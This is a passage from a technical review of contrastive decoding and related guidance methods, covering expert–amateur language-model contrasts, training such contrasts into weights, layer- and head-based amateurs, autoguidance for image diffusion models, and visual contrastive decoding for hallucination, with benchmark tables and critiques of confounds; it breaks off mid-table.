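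O'Brien and Lewis also compared 26,000 sampled answers written with the contrast to as many written without it. The contrastive answers copied fewer words from the question, and accuracy rose from 44.6% to 51.1%. Average length was about the same (217 characters against 215), and the answers followed the required format about as often, so length and formatting can't explain the improvement. The contrast gave no consistent benefit when they removed the worked steps from the prompt. These results suggest that the contrast helps the model choose which step to write next. It is still unclear whether less copying causes better reasoning or only accompanies it.

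### Current models

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. *LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured 95.2% on GSM8K without contrast for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a tuned model about a ninth the size of LLaMA-65B. A method that adds six points to a score of 51% has little room to improve on 95.2%.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, measured the contrast in recent model pairs such as Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.2-1B. At 81% of positions, the log-ratio of the token that contrastive decoding ranked first was between −1 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, a log-ratio of 1 multiplies a token's weight by only 1.65, so the amateur changes the expert's probabilities modestly at most positions.

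The amateur also adds relatively more computation than it used to. O'Brien and Lewis estimated that theirs added 3.25%, but Qwen3-1.7B is about a fifth the size of its expert. Liu and colleagues used speculative decoding, in which a very small network drafts several tokens and the larger models check them all at once. This made contrastive decoding 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast on average without changing its output distribution. *LoopCD* (2026) uses no second model. It works on looped language models, which pass the text through the same layers several times, and contrasts the last pass with an earlier one.

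Training the contrast into the weights avoids this cost as well.

### Writing training text with the contrast

One way to train the gain in is to generate text with contrastive decoding and then train a new model on it in the ordinary way. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) tests this in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to learn as much as possible from 100 million words. The researchers first trained models of about 100 million parameters on a corpus of that size. They took a good checkpoint as the expert and a very early one, from step 500, as the amateur, and used the pair to continue openings that neither had seen in training. Then they trained new models from scratch on a mixture of 70% original and 30% synthetic text, with ten runs for each kind of text.

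| Measure | Original text only | With ordinary samples | With contrastive samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of objects in a story | 27.82 | 28.14 | 30.38 |
| Forming new words | 66.90 | 64.67 | 70.55 |
| World knowledge | 53.18 | 53.17 | 53.80 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 71.03 | 72.09 | 71.72 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 24.46 | 23.56 | 23.73 |

Contrastive samples did better on the first three tests, while ordinary samples did slightly better on grammar and on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. The experimenters conclude that contrastive text helps with reasoning and ordinary text with surface language. The table only partly supports this, because the largest difference is on forming new words, such as nouns from adjectives, which is hardly a reasoning task.

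The cutoff isn't responsible for the gain. In a control run that kept the cutoff but dropped the amateur, the score for tracking objects fell to 25.47, below the score of the model that had no synthetic text.

The choice of amateur made a large difference, though. Across all the tests except perplexity, the early checkpoint gave an average relative gain of 4.9%, the best smaller amateur gave 3.6%, and an amateur made by randomly disabling parts of the expert's attention gave 3.3%. Ordinary sampling from the 200 most likely tokens, with no amateur, gave 3.7%. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint for that test, so the scores show the best each kind of text can achieve.

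Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, used more recent models and a different contrast. Their expert was a finished chat model, such as Qwen3-8B or Gemma 3 27B, and their amateur was the same model before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used the pair to answer 250,333 user requests, then trained other models on the answers. They expected the subtraction to remove knowledge the two versions share and leave the behaviour post-training had added.

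On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the contrastive answers made better training data than the chat model's ordinary answers in all nine combinations of teacher and student, with an average gain of 5.1 percentage points. When the benchmark corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, the average gain falls to 3.4 points, and one combination gets worse (from 47.9 to 44.1). Length therefore seems to account for some of the improvement but not most of it. All three main benchmarks rely on AI judges, so they are a poor test of whether the students became more accurate.

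### Passing a preference to a stronger model

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses a similar before-and-after contrast, but between two versions of a *small* model, to train a larger one. The method, called ConG, has three steps:

1. The experimenters train a small model, such as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with DPO on its own answers, which a separate reward model has ranked.
2. They write answers by contrastive decoding, with the small model after this training as the expert and the same model before it as the amateur. They fine-tune a larger model, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these answers.
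3. They train the larger model with DPO, using the contrastive answers as chosen and the larger model's own new answers as rejected.

In the last step, the larger model supplies the rejected answers. The justification is that contrastive decoding picks tokens with a high log-ratio, which here approximates the reward that the small model has learned. Fine-tuning reproduces this selection only imperfectly, so the larger model's own answers should have a lower log-ratio on average.

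The 7B model started with an average win rate of 35.2% on two chat benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the small model's ordinary answers left it at 35.9%, while fine-tuning on the same small model's contrastive answers raised it to 48.0%, so the contrast clearly made a difference. The DPO step raised it further, to 52.7%. The methods ranked in the same order with GPT-5 as the judge, and with human raters on a tenth of the data.

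After its own DPO training, the "weak" 3B model had a win rate of 37.8%, above the 7B model's starting point, so the smaller model was already better at the behaviour these benchmarks measure.

The larger model didn't become more accurate. Its score went from 80.4 to 80.2 on GSM8K and from 71.8 to 71.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The paper fairly presents these scores as evidence that ConG does no harm. They also indicate that the larger model picked up a reward model's preferences from the contrast, since training towards those preferences was the main difference between the two versions of the small model.

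### Training on the disagreements

LightReasoner changes the expert's weights without generating a new dataset of complete answers. The expert begins to solve a maths problem, and both models predict every next token. Wang, Chen and colleagues keep only the positions where the KL divergence between the two predictions exceeds 0.4, which is about 20% of them. At each of these positions they build a target from the tokens that pass a plausibility cutoff, here with $\alpha = 0.2$:

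$$v_C(a) = \frac{p_{\text{exp}}(a)/p_{\text{ama}}(a)}{\sum_{b} p_{\text{exp}}(b)/p_{\text{ama}}(b)}$$

The sum covers the surviving tokens. The expert is then trained to match this target. In the Australia example, the KL divergence is 0.48, so the position is included, and the target gives "Canberra" a probability of 84%, up from the expert's 42%.

Because LightReasoner doesn't use an answer key, it also risks strengthening mistakes that the expert makes more often than the amateur. To reduce this risk, Wang, Chen and colleagues took easy problems from GSM8K's training set and used only the first 128 tokens of each solution, where errors are less common.

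The amateur was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general model. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests, nearly all of them maths. The middle column is for ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's own solutions, keeping only those whose answers matched the answer key.

| Expert | Before | Fine-tuning on checked solutions | LightReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.4 | 50.1 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.0 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
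| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.3 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 67.7 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 73.2 | 73.6 | 72.7 |

Training the first model with LightReasoner took half an hour on one processor, while training it on the checked solutions took four hours. On GSM8K alone, LightReasoner raised the model's accuracy from 42.5% to 70.6%.

But the two models that were already instruction-tuned gained almost nothing or got slightly worse. The tuned version of the first model scores 84.8% on GSM8K, so the untuned version probably had much of the necessary ability but failed to use it. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the effect as activating dormant reasoning. In one control run, they trained the untuned model on its own solutions, with no amateur and no selection of positions. This still produced almost half of the full gain on GSM8K, raising the score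 to 55.5%, though accuracy on some other tests fell.

Their other control runs tested the two parts of the method separately. The full method averaged 54.0 across six tests. The average was 53.8 when they trained on all positions instead of those with the most disagreement, and 44.8 when they kept the selection but dropped the contrastive target. Selecting positions therefore saves computation but has little effect on accuracy. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the target built from the amateur.

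Training against a weaker amateur doesn't always improve the expert. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the 7B maths model against the 1.5B maths model, which scored 15 points lower on GSM8K, the 7B model's average on five tests fell from 63.9 to 60.9. Using a general 1.5B model instead, which scored 50 points lower, raised the average from 63.9 to 70.2. The 1.5B maths model had received the same specialised training as the expert, so subtracting its predictions may have removed some of what the expert had learned from that training.

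### How much of the decoding gain reaches the weights

Contrastive decoding compares the two models afresh at every token. A trained model has no amateur to consult and has to generalise from the comparisons in its training data. Ichinose and colleagues give a reason to think this is possible. If post-training moves the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the log-ratio between the finished model and its earlier version is approximately

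$$\log\frac{p_{\text{post}}(v)}{p_{\text{pre}}(v)} \approx \Delta\theta^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{pre}}(v)$$

A token scores high when training on it would push the weights in the direction that post-training moved them, so contrastive text is rich in tokens that teach what post-training taught. Ichinose and colleagues checked this by measuring the angle between the weight change from training on their data and the original $\Delta\theta$. The angle was smaller for contrastive answers than for ordinary ones, and the difference grew with the amount of data.

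A network can still fail to learn a signal this small. Liu and colleagues trained their drafting networks to imitate the contrastive distribution instead of the expert's own. This did not increase the number of drafted tokens the larger models accepted in three of four settings, and increased it by less than 1% in the fourth. The drafting networks' errors in imitating the expert were usually larger than the correction they were supposed to learn. LightReasoner avoids this problem because it trains the expert itself, which starts with no imitation error.

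The main comparisons for both ConG and LightReasoner are with other training methods, not with contrastive decoding by the same pair of models, so they don't show how much of the decoding gain survives training. In the experiments of Ichinose and colleagues, there may have been no decoding gain to preserve. An AI judge rated the contrastive answers about as highly as the chat model's ordinary ones, yet students trained on the contrastive answers did better. Text can evidently be more useful for training without being better to read, so testing only the generated answers would have missed the benefit.

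## Which kinds of damage give a useful contrast?

Contrastive decoding needs an amateur with the same vocabulary as the expert, and some model families don't include one. Mistral-7B, for example, had no smaller version when Phan, Tran and Phan (2024) wrote *Distillation Contrastive Decoding*. Researchers can instead make the amateur from the full model by stopping it early, skipping layers, disabling attention heads or adding random faults to its calculations. Each of these makes the copy less accurate, but that alone doesn't make the contrast useful.

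Suppose the full model answers 80% of questions correctly and makes careless slips on the other 20%. One handicap doubles the slips, so the copy is right 60% of the time and slips 40% of the time. Another handicap makes the model write gibberish a quarter of the time and changes nothing else, so this copy is also right 60% of the time, but slips 15% of the time and writes gibberish 25% of the time. With an exponent of 1, the contrast with the first copy raises the full model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, while the contrast with the second leaves it at exactly 80%. The full model is 1.33 times as likely as the second copy to give a right answer and also 1.33 times as likely to slip, so the contrast boosts both equally and penalizes only gibberish, which the full model never writes.

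The first copy has *compatible errors*, meaning the full model's own errors made larger. The idea comes from Karras and colleagues, who tested it directly on image generators. The evidence from language models is less direct, and nearly all of it concerns generation with unchanged weights. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, treats contrasts between layers as one branch of contrastive decoding.

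### Early layers against late ones

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and an output component turns the last layer's result into token probabilities. Applying the same component to an earlier layer's result, known as early exit, gives a rough idea of what the network would predict if it stopped there. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) use this early prediction as the amateur. They score each token by

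$$\log \frac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)}$$

where $q_N$ is the final layer's distribution and $q_M$ the earlier layer's. They keep the plausibility cutoff from contrastive decoding. In their example, the right answer is "Olympia", the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, while the probability of "Olympia" rises in the upper layers, so the subtraction favours "Olympia".

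For each token, DoLa chooses the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. When LLaMA-7B wrote that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year kept changing until the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" settled about halfway up. Choosing a layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding. Using a fixed layer was also unreliable, since layer 10 worked best on one sample of maths problems and layer 2 on another.

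The table shows results for the original LLaMA models, before and after adding the contrast. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and its main score is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Refusals on TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
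| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

A refusal ("I have no comment") counts as true but uninformative, so a model can improve its TruthfulQA score just by refusing less. This explains nearly all of the 33B model's gain. Among its other answers, the share that were both true and informative rose only from 51% to 53%. For the 7B model, the same share rose from 28% to 41%, so the contrast did improve that model's answers.

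Ordinary contrastive decoding had the opposite side effect. With LLaMA-7B as the amateur, the 33B model's refusal rate rose from 38% to 63%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that this happened because the prompt mentioned "I have no comment" as a possible reply and the larger model was better at following instructions. The contrast would then have amplified its tendency to give that reply.

Layer contrasts have a different effect in small models. In *The Benefits of Bad Advice* (2023), Gera, Friedman and colleagues froze GPT-2 Medium, trained a new output component for layer 12 and subtracted its predictions from those of layer 24. This greatly reduced repetition. When the model always chose the most likely token on Wikipedia prompts, a score for the variety of its word sequences rose from 0.21 to 0.75. Accuracy on LAMBADA, where a model has to use a whole passage to predict a word, rose from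 43% to 55%, compared with 51% for a GPT-2 model four times the size.

However, the contrast did not improve GPT-2 Medium's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text, and Gera and colleagues noticed, but did not measure, that the model could invent more facts. Chuang and colleagues found no gain in factual accuracy from contrasting layers in a small GPT-2. They think the method works only in large models, which store different kinds of knowledge at different depths. In a small model, the early layers probably produce more repetition than the late ones but hold almost as much factual knowledge, so the contrast mainly removes repetition.

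Later layers aren't always better, either. *Beyond Tokens* describes work on models that read images, where important visual features are present in early layers but get distorted before the output.

### Why early exit fails on newer models

In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined DoLa's early-layer predictions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 trivia questions. The full model's predictions had an average entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, of 1.37. The early layer's averaged 11.75, the same as a uniform choice among about 127,000 tokens, which is nearly the model's whole vocabulary. The 25 most likely tokens in each of the two predictions had, on average, only 0.43 tokens in common.

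An amateur that gives every token the same probability $q_M$ contributes nothing, because subtracting $\log q_M$ lowers every score equally and the softmax returns the full model's own distribution. Choosing the layer that differs most from the final one makes this problem more likely, since a layer with no information about the answer also differs greatly from the final one. Yu and colleagues found that DoLa, which chooses layers this way, often picked the earliest one available.

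Measurements in *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) fit this explanation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa changed accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by less than 0.1 points. The share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA fell from 44.6% to 43.7% or 43.5%, depending on which layers DoLa could choose from.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 layer-contrast settings on 200 wrong answers and 200 right answers that models gave with high confidence. Each setting had to keep at least 97% of the right answers. None gave a meaningful net gain. One setting for Mistral-7B corrected 11% of the errors but lost 8% of the right answers. Another, for a different model, lost no right answers but corrected only 2% of the errors. The paper's explanation is that the middle layers contain little about rarely mentioned facts, so subtracting their predictions adds noise. These errors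 look like the shared misconceptions discussed earlier, which a contrast can't detect.

### Skipping layers and disabling attention heads

Yu and colleagues replaced early exit with a copy that runs to the end but skips some layers. They removed one layer at a time, measured how much accuracy fell on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, and then skipped the few layers whose removal did the most harm. In a trial that skipped eight middle layers, the copy's predictions had an entropy of 2.27. The copy was worse than the full model, but the two still had many likely answers in common, sharing an average of 15.5 of their 25 most likely tokens.

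The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Early exit (DoLa) | Skipped layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |

The large gain on TruthfulQA is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Yu and colleagues used questions from the same test to choose the layers, and most of the gain came from the share of informative answers, which rose from 42% to 85%, while the share of true answers rose from 89% to 93%. Factual recall improved by about half a point. The four-point gain on GSM8K is more convincing because they chose the layers without any maths, although they tuned the strength of the contrast for each test.

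Disabling attention heads is a narrower handicap. Gema and colleagues looked for retrieval heads, the heads that copy information out of the prompt, by hiding a fact in a long text and recording which heads were active in copying it. They set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero and used the damaged copy as the amateur in O'Brien and Lewis's formula. In the main version, the exponent $\beta$ is the entropy of the full model's prediction, so the contrast is strongest where the model is least certain. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were:

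| Test | Ordinary decoding | With the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency with facts | 47.6 | 66.1 |
| MemoTrap: following an instruction against a memorised phrase | 65.9 | 74.1 |
| NQ-Swap: answering from a document with an altered fact | 60.6 | 66.1 |
| MuSiQue: several-step questions, with documents | 69.8 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue: several-step questions, without documents | 14.6 | 13.9 |
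| TriviaQA: factual recall | 56.6 | 56.4 |
| PopQA: recall of obscure facts | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| IFEval: following checkable instructions | 70.2 | 68.4 |

The contrast helped when the model had to use text in the prompt and made almost no difference when it had to recall a fact. This is clearest in the two MuSiQue rows, where scores on the same kind of question rose with documents and fell slightly without them. This pattern is expected if the contrast depends on compatible errors. A model with working retrieval heads still sometimes misreads its prompt, and disabling those heads makes that error more common but affects the model's stored knowledge much less. Disabling more heads strengthened the effect on summaries and MemoTrap but lowered scores on factual recall.

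Unlike the other methods that damage the inside of a network, Ma and Okazaki's method uses the same handicap to make training pairs. If the pattern in the table carries over to training, these pairs should mainly improve work with long documents and do little for factual recall.

### Dropout and quantization in language models

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, and quantization stores its numbers with less precision. Phan, Tran and Phan tried both to make an amateur. They also gave the amateur worked examples with faulty reasoning, so their main results combine the effects of two handicaps. A control run with only the faulty examples helps separate them. The table gives accuracy for two Llama 2 models.

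| Amateur | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | StrategyQA, 7B | StrategyQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 29.4 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Faulty examples only | 16.0 | 31.6 | 63.2 | 69.7 |
| Faulty examples and quantization | 16.0 | 31.3 | 63.2 | 70.6 |
| Faulty examples and dropout | 17.3 | 33.2 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

The faulty examples account for more than half of the gain in every column. Quantization adds nothing except on StrategyQA with the larger model. Dropout adds 1.3 to 1.9 points. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, 1.3 points is only 17 more correct answers, which could be chance, but the improvement appears in all four columns.

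Dropout rates between 0.2 and 0.4 usually worked best, and both weaker and stronger dropout reduced accuracy. Phan and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the earlier finding that a much weaker amateur gives a better contrast. It is consistent with the early-exit results, where too much damage left an amateur with no useful predictions to subtract.

### Guiding an image generator with a worse version of itself

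The best evidence on which damage helps comes from image generation. Karras and colleagues call their method *autoguidance*. The guidance formula given earlier can also be written as

$$D_w = D_1 + (w-1)(D_1 - D_0)$$

where $D_1$ is the main model's guess and $D_0$ that of the worse version, called the guide.

The first test used a problem simple enough to plot. The data were points in a plane that formed two thin, branching shapes like trees, one for each class. A small network learned to generate points from one class, but many of its points landed in the empty space around the branches. In image generation, these points would correspond to broken or unrealistic pictures.

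Karras and colleagues trace the stray points to the training objective, which penalises a network heavily for giving too little probability to any training example. A network that can't fit the shape exactly therefore spreads its probability too widely. A weaker network spreads it even more widely, so the ratio $p_1/p_0$ is high along the branches and falls with distance from them. Moving points towards a higher ratio brings them back to the branches.

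They compared three ways of doing this:

- **A guide that doesn't know the class.** This is the common form, *classifier-free guidance*. It removed the stray points but also pushed points away from the other class, and whole branches disappeared.
- **No guide, with every correction made 1.4 times as long.** Points gathered in the middle of the tree and left its outer branches empty.
- **A smaller, less trained guide that knows the class.** The guide had half as many units per layer and an eighth of the training steps. Points returned to the branches, and no part of the tree systematically disappeared.

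The main experiments used ImageNet-512, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes at a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels. They measured results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using features from an image-recognition network. FD-DINOv2 makes the same comparison with a different network. Lower scores are better on both.

| Guide for the EDM2-S model | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
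|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 68.64 |
| Doesn't know the class | 2.23 | 52.32 |
| Doesn't know the class, used at some noise levels only | 1.68 | 46.25 |
| Smaller, fully trained | 2.13 | 59.89 |
| Same size, less trained | 1.51 | 42.27 |
| Smaller, with 1/16 of the training | 1.34 | 36.67 |

Most of the improvement came from training the guide less, and using a smaller network added a little more. Halving the guide's training again worked almost as well, while the benefit slowly fell when its training was doubled. An early checkpoint was also the best amateur in the BabyLM experiment.

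Autoguidance also works without class labels, where classifier-free guidance can't be used, and it lowered FID there from 11.67 to 3.86. Training the guide added only 3.6% to the compute needed to train the main model. The FID figures are probably slightly better than typical results, because Karras and colleagues searched widely for the best settings and reported the best of three evaluations, but the differences are much too large for this to explain.

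### The test with matched and mismatched damage

Karras and colleagues then damaged a good model on purpose, so they knew exactly what was wrong with it. The undamaged model had an FID of 2.56. They applied a little damage to make a main model and twice as much to make a guide.

| Damage to main model | Damage to guide | Main model's FID | Guide's FID | Best guided FID | Best $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
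| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| 10% more input noise | 20% more input noise | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 | 2.00 |

When the main model and the guide had the same kind of damage, either dropout or extra noise, guidance undid it almost completely. When one had dropout and the other had extra noise, no amount of guidance helped, and the best setting was $w = 1$, which ignores the guide.

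Simple arithmetic predicts these results. Suppose the damage adds an error $e$ to the undamaged guess $D$, and twice the damage adds $2e$. Then

$$D_w = w(D + e) + (1-w)(D + 2e) = D + (2-w)\,e$$

and the error vanishes at $w = 2$, close to the best values in the table. If the guide has an unrelated error $f$ instead, the result is $D + we - (w-1)f$. Raising $w$ above 1 now enlarges the main model's error and adds the guide's error in reverse.

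The same formula shows why it's hard to make a guide by damaging a healthy model. With $e = 0$, guidance gives $D - (w-1)f$, which corrects for a fault the model never had. Karras and colleagues tried guides made by artificially damaging the main model, and these "did not work at all". Giving the guide less training data didn't help either. Reducing training or capacity is different, because every real model is limited in both to some degree.

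The damage also has to produce errors in the same direction as the main model's, and using the same type of damage doesn't guarantee this. When the main model was already quantized, a guide with even lower precision didn't help. Rounding errors at two levels of precision are probably largely unrelated, so the coarser version doesn't make the same errors on a larger scale. This may also be why quantization added so little in the language experiments.

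### Is dropout in the same model enough?

Gu and Hou (2025) argue in *In-situ Autoguidance* that image models don't need a separately trained guide. At each step they run the model twice, once normally and once with dropout switched on, and use the second result as the guide. They call dropout "the ultimate form of compatible degradation" because both runs share the same weights.

Gu and Hou's own results don't support this. On ImageNet-512 with EDM2-S, their method reached an FID of 2.57, compared with 2.56 without guidance and 1.34 with a smaller, less trained guide. FD-DINOv2 got much worse, rising from 68.64 to 90.05. Some of that rise may come from the settings, since Karras and colleagues tuned the unguided model separately for each measure and Gu and Hou report a single configuration, but neither measure improved. Gu and Hou describe the FID result as a strong baseline for guidance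 with no added overhead, but an unguided model does as well with half the computation.

They may also have set the weight too high. Their formula is $D_1 + w(D_1 - D_0)$, so their weight of 2 equals a weight of 3 in the formula used by Karras and colleagues, whose best value for this model was 2.1. The lowest weight they tried equals 2 in that formula. A lower weight might have done less harm, but the arithmetic above gives no reason to expect a gain. Sharing parameters doesn't make the errors compatible, because the model already works well without dropout and removing random units doesn't necessarily exaggerate its remaining errors.

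Their method did work on the two-dimensional problem, where it removed stray points almost as well as a trained guide. Dropout may have spread the small network's predictions much as undertraining does. If so, the toy problem is a poor predictor of what happens in a large image model.

Other researchers make guides by damaging the main model. *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses randomly chosen parts of the network, on the hypothesis that they make the full model's errors more strongly. It notes that a smaller, less trained version is often unavailable for large published models. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) lists changing the network's architecture during generation as a standard way to make a guide. Some of these methods disturb the attention maps, which determine how much each part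 of the image draws on the others, and subtract the disturbed prediction from the normal one. Karras and colleagues left open whether disturbing attention would add anything to autoguidance. Their failed attempts with artificial damage don't rule it out, because the disturbance could happen to resemble a real weakness of the model.

### Does guidance really cancel errors?

*Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) disputes the explanation that guidance works by cancelling errors. If guidance worked this way, the best setting should bring the model's guesses closer to the correct ones. But the settings people use in practice are well above those that would minimise the error, and they increase it.

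The paper's alternative explanation is that guidance helps by changing how much a model's predictions vary. Many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, and a diffusion model learns to predict only their average. Because training is random, each model's predictions scatter around that average, and those of a weaker model spread more widely but in the same shape.

A short calculation shows how. If two models have independent errors with variances $v_1$ and $v_0$, the variance of the combined guess is

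$$w^2 v_1 + (1-w)^2 v_0$$

With both variances equal to 1, the result is 0.5 halfway between the models, at $w = 0.5$, and 5 at both $w = 2$ and $w = -1$. Mixing two models therefore reduces variation, while moving past either one increases it. This suggests that guidance could work in both directions, even past the worse model. The paper reports such a case with two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas. Guiding in either direction improved FID and FD-DINOv2, and every mixture was worse than either model alone. It is hard to explain why both directions help if guidance works by cancelling the weaker model's errors.

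The test with matched damage still supports cancellation, because guidance brought the damaged models back to an FID of about 2.56, the undamaged model's score, and no lower. But a less trained guide improved an undamaged model from 2.56 to 1.34, which may have a different cause. Compatibility matters under both explanations, since the newer one also requires the guide's predictions to vary in the same shape as the main model's.

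The two explanations lead to different advice about how strongly to use a guide. *Guidance as Variance Matching* derives a formula for the guidance weight and predicts that an earlier checkpoint of the main model needs a larger weight than a separately trained guide. A checkpoint from the same training run presumably shares more of the main model's random errors, so it differs less from the main model.

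Even a compatible guide differs from the main model in ways unrelated to quality. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) describes how increasing the guidance weight first corrects the intended errors, then exaggerates small differences such as colour saturation, until the harm outweighs the benefit. A developer who sees oversaturated images can lower the guidance weight and generate them again, but if the contrast has been trained into the model, the same correction requires retraining.

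## What does a model learn from its own answers to a degraded image or a missing document?

When an image is too noisy to read, a model relies on what it learned from its training data. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise to a picture of a black banana. As the noise increased, the model became less likely to call the banana black and more likely to call it yellow or green. Noise also made models more likely to report common objects that weren't in the image, such as ones that often appear near a dining table.

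These look like compatible errors, since models make the same mistakes with clear images, only less often. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) therefore uses a noisy image as the handicap and applies O'Brien and Lewis's formula with the handicapped model as the amateur. Leng and colleagues set the contrast strength, $\alpha$, to 1 and kept the plausibility cutoff.

They tested it mainly on POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", where the right answer is "yes" half the time. The absent objects are chosen either at random, from common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"). On photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7% with random objects and from 79.0% to 80.9% with adversarial ones. In both cases, the model recognised about 83% of the objects that were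 present, up from 73%. However, the baseline picked its answers by random sampling rather than by taking the most likely one.

### Better sight or more yeses?

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that VCD's gains do not come from better perception of the image. They repeated the test with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and counted how often LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes".

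| Method | Accuracy, COCO random | "Yes" | Accuracy, GQA adversarial | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Noisy image | 76.7 | 28.2 | 71.5 | 41.3 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

With a noisy image, the model mostly answers "no", so subtracting those predictions makes "yes" more likely. This helps on the COCO questions, where the model answered "yes" too rarely. It hurts on the GQA questions (from another image collection), where the model already answered "yes" too often.

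Yin and colleagues then produced the same shift with two methods that can't improve vision. In the first, they added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and in the second, they changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. On the COCO questions with random objects, the second method beat VCD on all three models they tested. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, VCD scored 89.2%, the added instruction 90.2% and the changed answers 90.0%.

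The cutoff explains much of the gain over random sampling. In one example, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven, but the cutoff removes "yes" because it has less than a tenth of the probability of "no". Across Yin and colleagues' nine combinations of model and question type on GQA, the cutoff alone gives about 70% of VCD's average gain, so their conclusion that it accounts for nearly all of the gain is somewhat too strong.

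A general shift towards "yes" doesn't fit every model either. In Leng and colleagues' results for InstructBLIP on COCO with random objects, precision rose from 81.7% to 88.6% while recall stayed at about 79%, so the model said "yes" less often, about 45% of the time instead of 48%. The cutoff could still explain the improvement, because it removes unlikely answers whether they are "yes" or "no".

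In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked whether a simple shift in the model's answers might be hiding a useful signal. They took the POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" and measured how much VCD changed the log-odds of that answer. VCD raised them by 3.60 on average when the object was present and by 3.32 when it was absent. The change was almost useless for telling the two cases apart. They also found that the model still detects the object fairly well through the noise, so the subtraction cancels most of the useful information.

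They also replaced the contrast with the same number added to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. The best number gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and did better than all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose it using the same questions, so the comparison slightly favors it.

Their case is weaker for one of the other methods, which gives the copy only the image regions that the model attends to least. The log-odds rose by 3.11 for present objects and 1.61 for absent ones. That difference carries some information, but whether the object was present explained less than 3% of the variation.

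The criticism also holds for image captions. In Bendre and colleagues' tests, 57.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's sampled captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. VCD lowered this only to 57.2%, while the cutoff alone lowered it to 53.4% and greedy decoding to 50.0%. When they kept the cutoff but replaced the contrast with random noise, the rate was 51.4%.

### Where the contrast still helps

The best evidence for VCD comes from a different kind of question. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked models to name dishes in photographs and to answer questions blind people had asked about their own photos. The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, before and after adding VCD.

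| Model | Naming dishes | Blind people's photos |
|---|---|---|
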